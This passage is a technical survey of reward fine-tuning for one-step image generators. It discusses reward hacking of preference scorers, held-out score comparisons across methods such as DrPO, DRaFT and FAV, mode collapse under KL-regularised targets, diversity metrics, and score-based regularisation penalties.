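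A held-out score can also share the target reward's mistakes. PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and the aesthetic predictor runs on CLIP features. If CLIP overrates some kind of picture, all three scores may rise while the pictures get worse. ImageReward is built on BLIP instead, so it is a somewhat more independent check on the other three, but it was also trained on people's judgements of generated images.

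### When the reward is file size

Reward hacking is hard to define when the reward is file size, because that reward contains no error to exploit. JPEG compresses smooth areas well and fine detail badly, so images full of random noise give large files and a blank image gives a smaller file than any photograph. A developer who cares only about file size should be satisfied with these results. They count as reward hacking only if the developer also wants the picture to still show its subject, which the reward does not measure.

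The reward-tilted distribution captures part of this wish, because it gives little weight to pictures that the reference generator almost never makes. How much this helps depends on β. If a noise picture's file is 1 KB larger than an ordinary picture's, and β is 20, as in Hwang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, tilting multiplies the odds of noise by e²⁰, or about 485 million. Noise then makes up about 0.05% of the target if the reference generator produces it once in 10¹² pictures, but about 83% if it produces it once in 10⁸. In the second case, a generator that returns mostly noise matches its target, and the problem is the choice of β.

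Hwang and colleagues observed milder versions of both solutions in their DPO baseline on ImageNet. DPO added high-frequency patterns across the whole image when the reward favoured large files and flattened the background when it favoured small ones. They report that their method changed the image's texture but preserved its structure. DPO's aesthetic score fell on both tasks while its reward rose, so these runs count as reward hacking if the developer wanted attractive images.

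The aesthetic score measures what was lost only indirectly. A classifier that tests whether a goldfish still looks like a goldfish would be more direct. The flattened background may not be a failure, since a person who had to make a picture's file smaller might well simplify the background too.

### What hacked pictures look like

Tuning toward preference scores tends to produce artefacts in colour and texture. *Flash-DMD* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports this in two earlier methods for tuning few-step generators. Hyper-SD, which used ImageReward, produced overexposed pictures that resembled oil paintings, and PSO, which used PickScore, produced smooth pictures with little detail. Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern with HPS, which led Janus-Pro to produce vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours.

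The scores that Chen and colleagues report show how easily a held-out score can miss such changes. Of the four tuned models they compared, Hyper-SD had the highest ImageReward and also the highest HPSv2, so a developer who used HPSv2 as the check would have seen no problem. Fine-tuning the distilled generator DMD2 with PSO raised PickScore from 0.2309 to 0.2338, along with ImageReward and a fifth score, MPS, but lowered CLIP similarity from 0.3302 to 0.3285 and HPSv2 from 0.2937 to 0.2897. The evidence for the oil-painting look and the smoothing therefore comes mainly from example pictures, which Chen and colleagues chose to illustrate the advantages of their own method.

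They attribute both effects to which steps the training signal reaches. A few-step generator sets the layout in its early, noisy steps and the details in its last steps. When the reward is computed on the finished picture and training reaches only the last steps, the generator can raise the score by changing colours and textures but not the composition. Their remedy includes training on the noisy steps and continuing distillation alongside the reward.

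This explanation cannot apply unchanged to a one-step generator, which determines layout and detail in a single call. The reward can therefore influence the composition from the start. It is unclear whether this reduces hacking, because changing the colours may still be the easiest way to raise the score.

Other rewards affect the content of the picture. When Hong and colleagues rewarded Janus-Pro for objects that a detector could find, it produced simpler scenes centred on those objects, with less variety and realism. In 2023, Black and colleagues used a reward based on a model's description of the picture. When prompted for a certain number of animals, their generator learned to write something resembling the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. The describing model could read the text and repeat it, so the reward rose without any improvement in counting.

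Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation*, point to repeated text and objects in the backgrounds of pictures from RG-LCM and Diff-Instruct++, two methods that combine distillation with reward gradients. They only hypothesise that reward hacking is the cause. Their measurements of the two methods, which they reimplemented with four steps, are more informative:

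| Model | Steps | HPS | CLIP score | ImageReward | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original diffusion model | 25 | 30.19 | 34.28 | 0.81 | 29.11 |
| Hyper-SD | 4 | 30.24 | 31.49 | 0.90 | 30.32 |
| RG-LCM | 4 | 31.44 | 29.14 | 0.67 | 52.01 |
| Diff-Instruct++ | 4 | 31.83 | 29.22 | 0.72 | 55.52 |

RG-LCM and Diff-Instruct++ both raised HPS while the other three measures got worse. The reduction from 25 steps to four may explain some of this, since Hyper-SD also has a lower CLIP score than the original model. But it probably doesn't explain the much higher FIDs, because Hyper-SD's FID is close to the original's. The pattern is consistent with reward hacking of HPS.

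Hong and colleagues also found structural flaws under every reward they tried, including distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether reward functions detect such flaws, they collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with a clean and a flawed picture for the same prompt. The aesthetic score rated the flawed picture higher in 118 pairs, which is worse than guessing. HPS rated it higher in 94 pairs and ImageReward in 62. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, because a detector can recognise a racket even if its frame is bent. The exact rates depend on how the researchers chose the pairs, but a reward that cannot detect bent rackets does not penalise them during training.

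### How DrPO affects scores it did not train on

Jiang and colleagues ran the most detailed check of this kind on a one-step generator. They used DrPO to fine-tune SD-Turbo on seven targets and measured five scores each time. In the table, ImageReward is multiplied by 10, and PickScore, CLIP similarity and HPSv2 are multiplied by 100.

| Target reward | PickScore | CLIP | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
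|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 21.88 | 26.47 | 6.05 | 5.75 | 35.80 |
| PickScore | 23.40 | 26.28 | 6.39 | 10.09 | 35.24 |
| CLIP | 21.04 | 28.62 | 5.49 | 3.31 | 36.82 |
| HPS | 21.13 | 27.82 | 5.40 | 5.60 | 39.42 |
| ImageReward | 21.54 | 23.98 | 6.31 | 16.25 | 32.56 |
| CLIP + PickScore | 23.01 | 28.60 | 6.33 | 10.08 | 37.36 |
| Aesthetic + PickScore | 22.78 | 23.61 | 7.43 | 8.51 | 31.38 |
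| CLIP + aesthetic + PickScore | 22.94 | 27.18 | 7.06 | 10.70 | 35.08 |

Training on aesthetic score and PickScore together produced the clearest signs of reward hacking. It raised the aesthetic score from 6.05 to 7.43, but CLIP similarity fell from 26.47 to 23.61 and HPSv2 from 35.80 to 31.38. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so it does not reward images for matching it. PickScore does use the prompt, and it also rose, but CLIP similarity still fell. Training on ImageReward alone had a similar effect, although ImageReward also uses the prompt.

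Each single-target run lowered at least two of the other four scores. With PickScore as the target, the declines were small, and the aesthetic score and ImageReward both rose. The other three targets caused larger declines.

Some of these declines may not be reward hacking, because the scorers may measure different qualities. CLIP and HPSv2 tend to rise and fall together across the runs. Training on either of them lowered the aesthetic score, while training on ImageReward, or on the aesthetic score with PickScore, lowered both CLIP and HPSv2. When training on HPSv2 lowered the aesthetic score, for example, the pictures may have become plainer and more faithful to their prompts. Human ratings would be needed to determine which changes are improvements, and the table contains none.

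Combining rewards helped when they measured different qualities. Combining CLIP and PickScore raised all five scores, including the three not used in training, and kept nearly all of the CLIP gain and about three quarters of the PickScore gain. Adding CLIP to the aesthetic score and PickScore recovered 84% of the loss in HPSv2 but reduced the aesthetic gain by about a quarter.

Luo and colleagues explain such results by assuming that good pictures score well under many rewards, whereas each reward overrates different bad ones, so pictures that score well under all of them tend to be good. Combining rewards therefore corrects only errors that the rewards do not share. Hong and colleagues found that training on HPS and an object detector together reduced the conflicts between scores but still produced structural flaws, which neither reward reliably penalises.

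Hong and colleagues therefore built a separate reward for visual flaws, ArtifactReward. They ask a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts and use the probability of the answer "no" as the score. They tuned the wording of the question on about 200 labelled pictures. ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, more than any other reward they tested. When they added it to HPS for the larger Janus-Pro model, GPT-4o's realism rating rose from 0.47 to 0.66, while its aesthetic rating fell from 0.65 to 0.58.

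DrPO could also use ArtifactReward for ranking. But the score would then be part of the target, so a developer would need a different measure to check for flaws it misses.

### Whether avoiding reward gradients prevents hacking

Methods that do not use reward gradients might seem less prone to hacking. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier paper that proposed this hypothesis about DRaFT and a related method. The reasoning is that the gradient of a neural scorer can point toward adversarial changes, which raise the score without improving the picture. A method that only ranks finished pictures must choose among those the generator makes, few of which will contain such changes by chance.

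A simple calculation supports the first part. If the scorer's error has a constant slope in a space with d dimensions, a step along that slope changes the error about √d times as much as a random step of the same length. SD-Turbo's latents have 16,384 dimensions, so √d is 128. An error too small to matter when ranking ordinary pictures can therefore still have a large influence on the gradient. However, DRaFT trains weights shared by all pictures instead of adjusting each picture separately. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, these are the same kind of LoRA weights that DrPO trains, so DRaFT can exploit only errors that a shared change in the weights can trigger in many pictures.

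The second part is weaker, because ranking also favours pictures that the scorer overrates. Let the score be r = q + e, where q is the true quality and e the scorer's error, and suppose that the two vary independently among the candidates and follow normal distributions with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e. If a picture scores Δ above average, then on average

Δ σ_e² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

of that advantage is error. With σ_q = 1 and σ_e = 0.5, error makes up a fifth of the advantage, so choosing high scores still mostly chooses good pictures. If training reduces the variation in quality to σ_q = 0.25 while the error varies as much as before, the share rises to four fifths. Ranking then selects mainly for the scorer's mistakes.

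Quality never falls in this example because q and e are independent. It can fall when the features that a scorer overrates also make pictures worse. The flawed pictures that Hong and colleagues collected suggest how this could happen in DrPO, which ranks 384 pairs per update in its standard setting. If a tenth of these pairs had one clean and one flawed picture, and the aesthetic score ranked them as it did in Hong and colleagues' test, the flawed picture would score higher in about 22 pairs and lower in about 16. This small imbalance could recur at every update. Each update also changes the generator, so later candidates may contain flaws that were rare at the start.

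Any method that reaches the reward-tilted distribution will favour overrated pictures, whether or not it uses the reward gradient. If the reward r is the picture's quality q plus the scorer's error e, then exp(βr) = exp(βq) exp(βe), so the error multiplies the picture's weight by exp(βe). At β = 3, a picture overrated by one point gets about 20 times the weight it would get for its quality alone. A more accurate method would reproduce this excess more closely.

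Experiments also contradict the claim that training without reward gradients prevents hacking. Hong and colleagues found hacking in Janus-Pro trained with reinforcement learning, which uses only reward values. PSO does not differentiate the reward either, yet Chen and colleagues report that it produced overly smooth images. DrPO's results include large drops in held-out scores, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in the ranking reward can steer the generator in the wrong direction.

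Gradient-free methods might still cause less reward hacking. Jiang and colleagues' main experiments allow a comparison because they train DrPO and two methods that use the reward gradient, DRaFT and VGG-Flow, on PickScore, with ImageReward as a held-out score. The table shows gains over the untuned generator, in the same units as above.

| Generator and prompts | Method | PickScore gain | ImageReward gain | ImageReward gain per point of PickScore |
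|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo, Pick-a-Pic | DRaFT | 2.81 | 3.88 | 1.4 |
| | VGG-Flow | 1.85 | 1.99 | 1.1 |
| | DrPO | 1.61 | 3.79 | 2.4 |
| SD-Turbo, Parti | DRaFT | 0.78 | 2.35 | 3.0 |
| | VGG-Flow | 0.70 | 1.13 | 1.6 |
| | DrPO | 0.70 | 2.09 | 3.0 |
| SDXL-Turbo, Pick-a-Pic | DRaFT | 2.00 | 3.34 | 1.7 |
| | VGG-Flow | 1.82 | 2.83 | 1.6 |
| | DrPO | 1.21 | 3.10 | 2.6 |
| SDXL-Turbo, Parti | DRaFT | 1.57 | 3.53 | 2.2 |
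| | VGG-Flow | 1.21 | 2.27 | 1.9 |
| | DrPO | 0.94 | 3.47 | 3.7 |

ImageReward rose in every case, so none of these runs shows reward hacking by that measure, even those that used reward gradients. DrPO gained more ImageReward per point of PickScore than DRaFT in three of the four settings. On SD-Turbo with Pick-a-Pic prompts, ImageReward rose by 2.4 per point of PickScore with DrPO and by 1.4 with DRaFT. In that setting, the aesthetic score rose by about 0.27 per point of PickScore with both methods.

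The higher ratio may simply reflect that DrPO raised PickScore less. Held-out scores often improve quickly at first and then level off, so the method that goes further looks less efficient. For SD-Turbo on Pick-a-Pic, a single curve can pass through both results. If p is the gain in PickScore and h the gain in ImageReward, the curve is

h = 3.66p − 0.81p².

On this curve, ImageReward peaks when PickScore has risen by about 2.26 points, which is more than DrPO's gain and less than DRaFT's. Two results are too few to show whether both methods follow a curve like this. If they do, stopping DRaFT earlier would have given the same balance as DrPO.

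SD-Turbo's results on Parti-Prompts come closer to a comparison at equal reward. DRaFT and DrPO reached PickScores of 23.07 and 22.99, and both had a ratio of 3.0. VGG-Flow had the same PickScore as DrPO but gained only about half as much ImageReward. DrPO therefore did better than VGG-Flow but no better than DRaFT, both of which use the reward gradient. The design of the update seems to matter at least as much as whether it uses the gradient.

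Jiang and colleagues also had Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, compare pairs of pictures for the same prompt, with instructions to penalise malformed objects and not to choose a picture just because it was sharper, glossier or more saturated. It consistently chose DrPO's pictures over those of the one-step baselines. This check is useful because the instructions target known signs of hacking, but it does not compare the methods at equal PickScore. That would require saving DRaFT at the point where its PickScore matches DrPO's final value on the same prompts, and then asking people which pictures they prefer.

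## Mode collapse

Mode collapse is visible only in sets of images. Tests for reward hacking score images one at a time, so a generator that returned the same excellent image every time for a given prompt could pass them all. A developer has to state the target distribution before looking for collapse, because it determines which kinds of image should remain.

At a high β, a generator can reach its target even if its images look alike. Mode averaging differs from mode collapse, but the two can occur together. For example, a generator that superimposes left-facing and right-facing dogs produces a blend of the two and no longer produces either one.

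Variety can also disappear within each prompt and survive across prompts. For any image feature,

total variance = average variance within a prompt + variance of the prompts' averages.

A generator that always returns one particular dog for "a dog" and one particular castle for "a castle" has lost the first term but kept the second. Its images for a thousand different prompts look varied, but four images generated from the prompt "a dog" are identical.

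### Why reward alone leads to a single image

Digital pictures of a fixed size and colour depth are finite in number, so for each prompt some picture x∗ has the highest reward, r_max. If a generator returns picture x with probability q(x), then

E_q[r] = Σ q(x) r(x) ≤ Σ q(x) r_max = r_max.

A generator's expected reward is at most r_max, the highest reward any picture can get, and equals r_max only if every picture with nonzero probability scores r_max. The generator G(z, c) = x∗, which ignores its noise and always returns one best picture, reaches this bound. If x∗ is the only best picture, every other distribution has a lower expected reward. If a thousand pictures tie for the highest reward, returning all of them gives the same expected reward as returning one, so the objective does not favor variety.

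*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to the objective rather than to poor exploration. In a simple model of how the collapse develops, training changes each picture's log-probability at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward. The log-ratio of two pictures then changes at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards, so after time t the distribution is proportional to p_ref(x) exp(t r(x)). Training time plays the role of β, much as the number of steps does in Hwang and colleagues' moving-reference method. Stopping early preserves variety only because the generator has not yet reached the optimum.

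### How much variety the target contains

The entropy of the shares gives a simple count of the kinds of image in a distribution. If kind i has share pᵢ, the effective number of kinds is

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

With three kinds, N is 3 when the shares are equal and 1 when all the pictures are of one kind. In the earlier example of dog photographs, drawings and oil paintings, the reference has N = 1.4, because 90% of its pictures are photographs. Tilting raises N to 2.0 at β = 1 and 2.9 at β = 2. N then falls to 2.5 at β = 3 and 1.0 at β = 10.

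Diversity can therefore rise before it vanishes. It rises here because the reward favours the rare kinds, which evens out the shares. If the reward had favoured photographs, N would have fallen from the start. A drop in diversity during fine-tuning does not prove collapse, and diversity can hold steady yet be too low for the target. At β = 2, a generator whose N stayed at 1.4 would have only half the effective number of kinds in its target.

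N also doesn't measure variety within each kind. The target in the example keeps the full range of oil paintings only because they all have the same reward, and real scorers rarely give two images the same score. If one oil painting scored half a point more than another, β = 10 would multiply its odds relative to the other by e⁵, or about 148, so the target would be narrow within that kind too.

### Whether regularised training collapses by design

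Some papers present the Kullback–Leibler penalty as a guarantee against collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best distribution under such a penalty gives every option a nonzero probability if the reference does, and concludes that the generator cannot collapse. *ProteinZero* (2025), on protein design, proves that moving a little probability away from a single output always improves the penalised objective. Neither result establishes how much probability the other outputs keep. At β = 10, the target in the dog example still contains photographs, but they make up only about one in 5.4 million pictures.

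GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula. Dividing the tilted probabilities of two pictures cancels Z:

q∗(x₁)/q∗(x₂) = [p_ref(x₁)/p_ref(x₂)] exp(β[r(x₁) − r(x₂)]).

Small differences in reward become large ratios of probability. GX-Chen and colleagues give a penalty weight of 0.001 (β = 1,000) as an example of weak regularisation. With that weight, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Equal rewards leave the reference odds unchanged, so a rare kind of picture stays rare relative to an equally good common one.

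They conclude that the objective itself reduces diversity, regardless of the algorithm that optimises it. If mode collapse means falling short of the target, most of what they describe is concentration, since the generator reaches a target that contains little variety. The result also depends on the settings, as the same formula doubled the effective number of kinds in the dog example at β = 2. Their argument is still a useful warning that adding a penalty does not guarantee variety, so developers have to calculate how much variety remains in the target for their chosen β and reward.

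Their remedy, MARA (Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation), changes the reward. It picks a good picture that is common under the reference as an anchor, and raises the reward of rarer good pictures until all have the same probability in the target. By the ratio above, a picture x with the same reward as the anchor a needs a bonus of

(1/β) log[p_ref(a)/p_ref(x)].

If drawings and oil paintings both had a reward of 1, drawings would stay nine times as common as oil paintings at every β. At β = 3, adding a bonus of (log 9)/3 ≈ 0.73 to the reward for oil paintings would make the two equally common. In tests on language models and a model that designs molecules, such bonuses improved diversity without reducing quality.

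*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a different change, which is to divide each reward by the probability of the outcome. Without a penalty, this makes each outcome's share proportional to its reward. In the original dog example, where photographs have a reward of 0, drawings 1 and oil paintings 2, a third of the pictures would be drawings, two thirds oil paintings and none photographs. Adding the same constant to every reward would therefore change the shares, although it would not change a tilted target.

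Both remedies need probabilities that a one-step image generator can't supply. A developer could approximate them by using a classifier to sort many generated images into kinds, then calculating each kind's share. The bonus would then be one number per kind, and training would not need the reward's derivative. This would protect only the kinds that the classifier distinguishes. GX-Chen and colleagues did not test image generators.

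### When the generator cannot represent its target

The usual explanation for mode collapse is the direction of the divergence being minimised. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) states that methods that minimise the reverse divergence KL(q‖q∗) tend to settle on a few modes, whereas minimising the forward divergence KL(q∗‖q) would make the generator cover them all.

For example, suppose the target consists of two equally common one-dimensional Gaussian clusters with variance 1, centred at −5 and 5, and the generator can produce only a single Gaussian. Covering one cluster exactly gives a reverse divergence of 0.69, whereas the best wide Gaussian over both gives about 3.3. Minimising the reverse divergence therefore makes the generator drop a cluster, which is mode collapse. The forward divergence is about 24 for the single cluster and 0.94 for a wide Gaussian, so minimising it makes the generator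 cover both clusters and place many samples in the empty middle, which is similar to mode averaging.

Neither problem arises for a generator that can produce both clusters, because both divergences are zero when it matches the target. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that adding a forward-divergence penalty to the reward produces a different target from the tilted one, and this target may be just as narrow. Adding the penalty is therefore not equivalent to minimising the forward divergence from the tilted target.

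The direction matters when the generator can't represent its target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a language model with this limitation, trained with weak regularisation, drifts toward producing nearly the same valid answer every time, even if the target contains many. The model then loses more variety than β alone would remove. The paper calls this prediction qualitative, and its argument uses the fact that language models generate text word by word.

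### What is particular to one step

A limit specific to one-step generators could produce the same effect. A network whose output varies continuously with its noise can't jump from one cluster of images to another, so some noise vectors must produce images in between. The share that do depends on how sharply the network's output can change as the noise changes.

Suppose a generator maps one-dimensional Gaussian noise to two equally common clusters separated by a gap of width 2, and its slope is at most 10. A stretch of noise at least 0.2 wide must then map into the gap. Because the clusters are equally common, this stretch lies at the middle of the Gaussian, so at least about 8% of the pictures fall in the gap. With a slope of at most 100, the minimum is about 0.8%. A many-step sampler can reach a high overall slope by multiplying moderate slopes, but a one-step generator must reach it in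 a single call.

Now suppose that pictures in the gap score one point less than those in the clusters, and that the reference generator also puts 8% of its pictures in the gap and 46% in each cluster. Keeping both clusters lowers the average reward by 0.08 points. Producing only one cluster avoids this loss, but its divergence from the reference is −log 0.46 ≈ 0.78, which adds a penalty of 0.78/β. Above β ≈ 10, the generator with one cluster achieves a higher regularised objective, even though the tilted target contains both clusters in equal amounts. A penalty of the correct form can thus fail to prevent the loss of a mode, though this toy calculation doesn't show how often real generators lose modes this way.

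If fine-tuning makes G less sensitive to its input noise, no later step can restore the lost variety. A few-step sampler that adds fresh noise between calls still has another source of variety, but a deterministic many-step sampler, like a one-step generator, has only its initial noise.

Some modes may be missing before fine-tuning begins. The kind of adversarial loss used in distillation penalizes images that look unrealistic, but it does not directly require the generator to produce every kind of real image. Tilting can't restore a kind of image that has zero probability under the reference. A fine-tuned generator may therefore match its target and still lack kinds of image that the original diffusion model produced, so a thorough test would compare it with both the target and the original model.

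### Diversity after tuning with FAV

Lee and colleagues directly measured the diversity of one-step generators tuned toward a reward. They fine-tuned four generators on the aesthetic score and compared DRaFT and FAV at similar values of that score. They measured diversity as the average cosine distance between pairs of pictures in the features of DreamSim, a network trained to imitate human judgements of visual similarity. StyleGAN-XL is an older, adversarially trained generator, and IMM (inductive moment matching) is a newer few-step model.

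| Generator | Steps | Aesthetic score: DRaFT | Aesthetic score: FAV | Diversity: untuned | Diversity: DRaFT | Diversity: FAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | 1 | 5.68 | 5.69 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Drifting model | 1 | 6.20 | 6.27 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| IMM | 4 | 6.17 | 6.26 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| iMeanFlow | 4 | 6.58 | 6.61 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

FAV kept more diversity than DRaFT on all four generators, at a slightly higher aesthetic score. HPSv2, a held-out score, also fell less with FAV on all four. The diversity advantage was largest for iMeanFlow, which used four steps. On StyleGAN-XL, a one-step generator, diversity fell by 0.11 with FAV and 0.14 with DRaFT, so FAV prevented only about a fifth of the loss. On the other one-step generator, it fell by 0.14 with FAV and 0.26 with DRaFT.

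Both methods used the exact reward gradient in these runs, so the table is not evidence that avoiding reward gradients protects diversity. Lee and colleagues report only the reward for FAV-B, the score-only variant. The difference more likely comes from FAV's pull toward the reference, since removing it led to collapse and the description of their DRaFT baseline mentions no such pull. Adding a reference penalty to DRaFT would show how much FAV's particles contribute beyond this pull.

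The measurements also don't show what kind of variety was lost. Lee and colleagues generated 32 pictures for each of 32 classes and computed the measure over all 1,024, but they do not say whether they compared pictures only within each class. If they compared every picture with every other, only 3% of the comparisons (31 of 1,023 for each picture) were within a class. Making all 32 pictures of every class identical would then lower the score by only about 0.025, even if those pictures had originally differed as much as pictures of different classes. DRaFT's drop of 0.28 on iMeanFlow would therefore mainly mean that different classes had come to look alike, perhaps through a shared style. If they compared pictures only within each class, the same drop is direct evidence that the pictures generated for a given request became less varied.

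How the methods rank on diversity also depends on the encoder. In the comparison with search methods on iMeanFlow, DreamSim diversity was 0.82 for best-of-256, 0.80 for ReNO and 0.75 for FAV. With CLIP features, the values were 0.41, 0.45 and 0.42. FAV is therefore the least diverse of the three under DreamSim, but slightly more diverse than best-of-256 under CLIP.

### What the diversity measures miss

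An example with a single feature shows why FID can't separate lost variety from an intended change. The formula becomes

FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)².

If the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a generator that always returns the average image has an FID of 1. A generator that keeps all the variety but shifts every image by one standard deviation also has an FID of 1, even though the reward may have been intended to produce that shift.

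FID can fall as the reward rises. In the diffusion results that Hwang and colleagues quote for large JPEG files, q-Learning raised the reward from 1.10 to 1.20 and lowered the FID from 29.90 to 26.64. The original generator's files were probably smaller than those of real images, so increasing the reward at first also made its images more like real ones.

Pairwise distance isolates variety better, but noise can inflate it. Suppose a collapsed generator returns the same picture each time with different random texture, and the texture adds an independent component to the features that is as strong as the picture's own. Two such pictures have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, so their cosine distance is also about 0.5, even though they show the same thing. Rewarding large JPEG files encourages this kind of texture.

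Average pairwise distance is also a poor measure of how many different pictures a generator makes. *ProteinZero* warns that a penalty on average cosine similarity may miss a collapse to a few outputs that point in opposing directions, and average distance has the same weakness. If a generator returns k pictures equally often, and their features are at right angles to one another, the average cosine distance is 1 − 1/k, so four pictures are enough to reach 0.75. Counting near-duplicates in a large sample would detect this kind of collapse.

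Recall and coverage test whether the generator misses kinds of image from the reference set. Recall is the share of reference pictures that fall in the neighbourhood of at least one generated picture. A neighbourhood is larger when the other generated pictures are further away, so a few strange outputs far from the rest can raise recall. Coverage avoids this by drawing the neighbourhoods around the reference pictures and measuring the share that contain a generated picture.

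Both metrics depend on the reference set. If a developer tunes a CIFAR-10 generator to produce dogs and measures recall against all ten classes, even a perfect dog generator will score only about 0.1. Real dog pictures would be a suitable reference set for that task. For a tilted target, the developer can build the set by drawing pictures from the reference generator and resampling them with probability proportional to exp(βr).

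The same weights give the diversity that the target itself should have. With pictures xᵢ from the reference generator for one prompt, wᵢ = exp(βr(xᵢ)) and d for the distance between two pictures, it is

D∗ = Σ wᵢwⱼ d(xᵢ, xⱼ) / Σ wᵢwⱼ,

where both sums run over pairs of different pictures. A fine-tuned generator with a diversity well below D∗ has probably collapsed, while one that matches it has lost no more than β implies, at least by this measure. If the rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an effective sample of 100 pictures takes about 270 pictures at β = 1 but 810,000 at β = 3. At SD-Turbo's 0.06 seconds per picture, that is 16 seconds or 13.5 hours for each prompt, plus the time for scoring. The test is therefore cheap for mild tilts and impractical for strong ones.

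The DrPO paper, like the one on transport steps, contains no direct measure of diversity. Jiang and colleagues report their preference scores with one image per prompt, so a generator whose output did not depend on its noise input could have achieved the same scores. Their main test used five seeds for each of 424 prompts. If those images still exist, comparing the ten pairs per prompt with the untuned generator's pairs would give a first measure of within-prompt diversity without further training.

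## Keeping the fine-tuned generator close to a reference

Most of the methods above penalise the generator for moving away from a reference, but the penalties differ. Hwang and colleagues measure the distance from the previous step's generator, DrPO compares groups of features, and the one-step version of DRaFT compares latents made from the same noise. A developer has to choose the reference, the distance measure, and the weight of the penalty relative to the reward. A heavy penalty toward a poor reference preserves the reference's faults, and even a good reference offers little protection if the distance measure can't detect the changes that the reward encourages.

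### Adding noise so that the distributions overlap

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between a one-step generator and its reference may be infinite. Luo (2024), in *Diff-Instruct++*, avoids this by comparing the pictures after adding noise, as TDM-R1 later did. Let x_t = x + tε be a picture x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation t. The integral KL divergence adds up the divergence between the noisy pictures over all noise levels:

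D = ∫ w(t) KL(p_θ,t ‖ p_ref,t) dt,

where p_θ,t and p_ref,t are the distributions of noisy pictures from the generator and the reference, and w(t) sets the importance of each noise level.

Suppose the reference is a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and a collapsed generator always returns 0. Without noise, the divergence between them is infinite. With noise, it falls from 1.81 at noise level t = 0.1 to 0.10 at t = 1 and 0.003 at t = 3. The collapse is therefore much harder to detect at high noise levels than at low ones.

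Nobody can compute D for images, but training needs only its derivative. At one noise level, the divergence is the average of log p_θ,t(x_t) − log p_ref,t(x_t). The generator's weights θ affect this average by moving x_t and by changing the function p_θ,t. The change in the function contributes nothing, because

E[∂ log p_θ,t(x_t)/∂θ] = ∫ ∂p_θ,t(x)/∂θ dx = ∂(1)/∂θ = 0.

That leaves

∇_θ KL = E[(∂x_t/∂θ)ᵀ (s_θ(x_t) − s_ref(x_t))],

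where s_θ and s_ref are the slopes of the two log-densities at x_t. (The diffusion literature calls these slopes "scores", but they have nothing to do with rewards.)

A diffusion model supplies such slopes. If D(x_t) is its estimate of the clean picture behind x_t, the slope is (D(x_t) − x_t)/t². The reference is already a diffusion model. For the generator, Luo trains an auxiliary diffusion model, which starts as a copy of the reference and learns to denoise the generator's own pictures. Since x_t cancels in the difference, the penalty pushes each picture along

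(D_ref(x_t) − D_aux(x_t))/t².

Training alternates between updating the auxiliary model on the latest pictures and updating the generator on the reward and the penalty.

The noise also weakens the penalty more for fine details than for broad features. If fine-tuning shifts a feature by m, and the feature has standard deviation σ under the reference, the divergence at noise level t is m²/[2(σ² + t²)]. Noise of t = 1 halves the penalty for a broad feature with σ = 1, but divides it by about 10,000 for a fine texture with σ = 0.01. The best generator under this objective therefore does not exactly match the reward-tilted distribution, and it may depart further in fine detail unless w(t) gives more weight to low noise levels.

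Luo tuned a one-step generator based on the diffusion model PixArt-α toward ImageReward. Increasing the reward's weight from 0 to 10 raised ImageReward from 0.74 to 1.24 and the aesthetic score from 5.91 to 6.19. PickScore stayed at 0.225, and CLIP similarity fell from 31.04 to 30.80. Luo observed that stronger rewards made pictures more colourful and more like paintings, and warned that too much weight may reduce diversity and realism, though the paper reports no measure of diversity.

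### Comparing slopes instead of densities

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *David and Goliath*, argue that the KL version easily collapses to painting-like pictures with high rewards. Their method, Diff-Instruct∗, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, penalises the difference between the slopes directly:

D = ∫ w(t) E[d(s_θ(x_t) − s_ref(x_t))] dt.

The function d is zero only when the slopes agree. The method averages d over noisy images from the current generator and treats this sampling distribution as fixed.

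Differentiating this seems to require ∂s_θ/∂θ, the effect of the weights on the slope of an unknown density. An identity removes the problem. For a given noisy picture, s_θ(x_t) equals the average of (x − x_t)/t² over the clean pictures x that could have produced it. For any function u, therefore,

E[u(x_t)ᵀ (s_θ(x_t) − (x − x_t)/t²)] = 0.

Because this holds for every θ, its derivative is also zero. One part of that derivative contains ∂s_θ/∂θ, and the rest comes from the movement of the samples x and x_t, which backpropagation can follow. The two parts cancel, so the computable part with its sign reversed gives the unknown one. Setting u to d′, the derivative of d, and using the auxiliary model for s_θ gives the loss at one noise level:

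L = −E[d′(y)ᵀ (D_aux(x_t) − x)/t²], with y = s_aux(x_t) − s_ref(x_t).

The auxiliary model is the same as before, but backpropagation must now pass through both diffusion models, whereas the KL version treats their outputs as constants.

The choice of d may be one source of stability. Luo, Zhang and colleagues use √(‖y‖² + c²) − c, where c is a constant. Its derivative, y/√(‖y‖² + c²), has length at most 1, so a very large disagreement between the slopes adds little more to an update than a moderate one does. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Luo's experiments with the KL version also scaled down the push when the two denoisers disagreed strongly.

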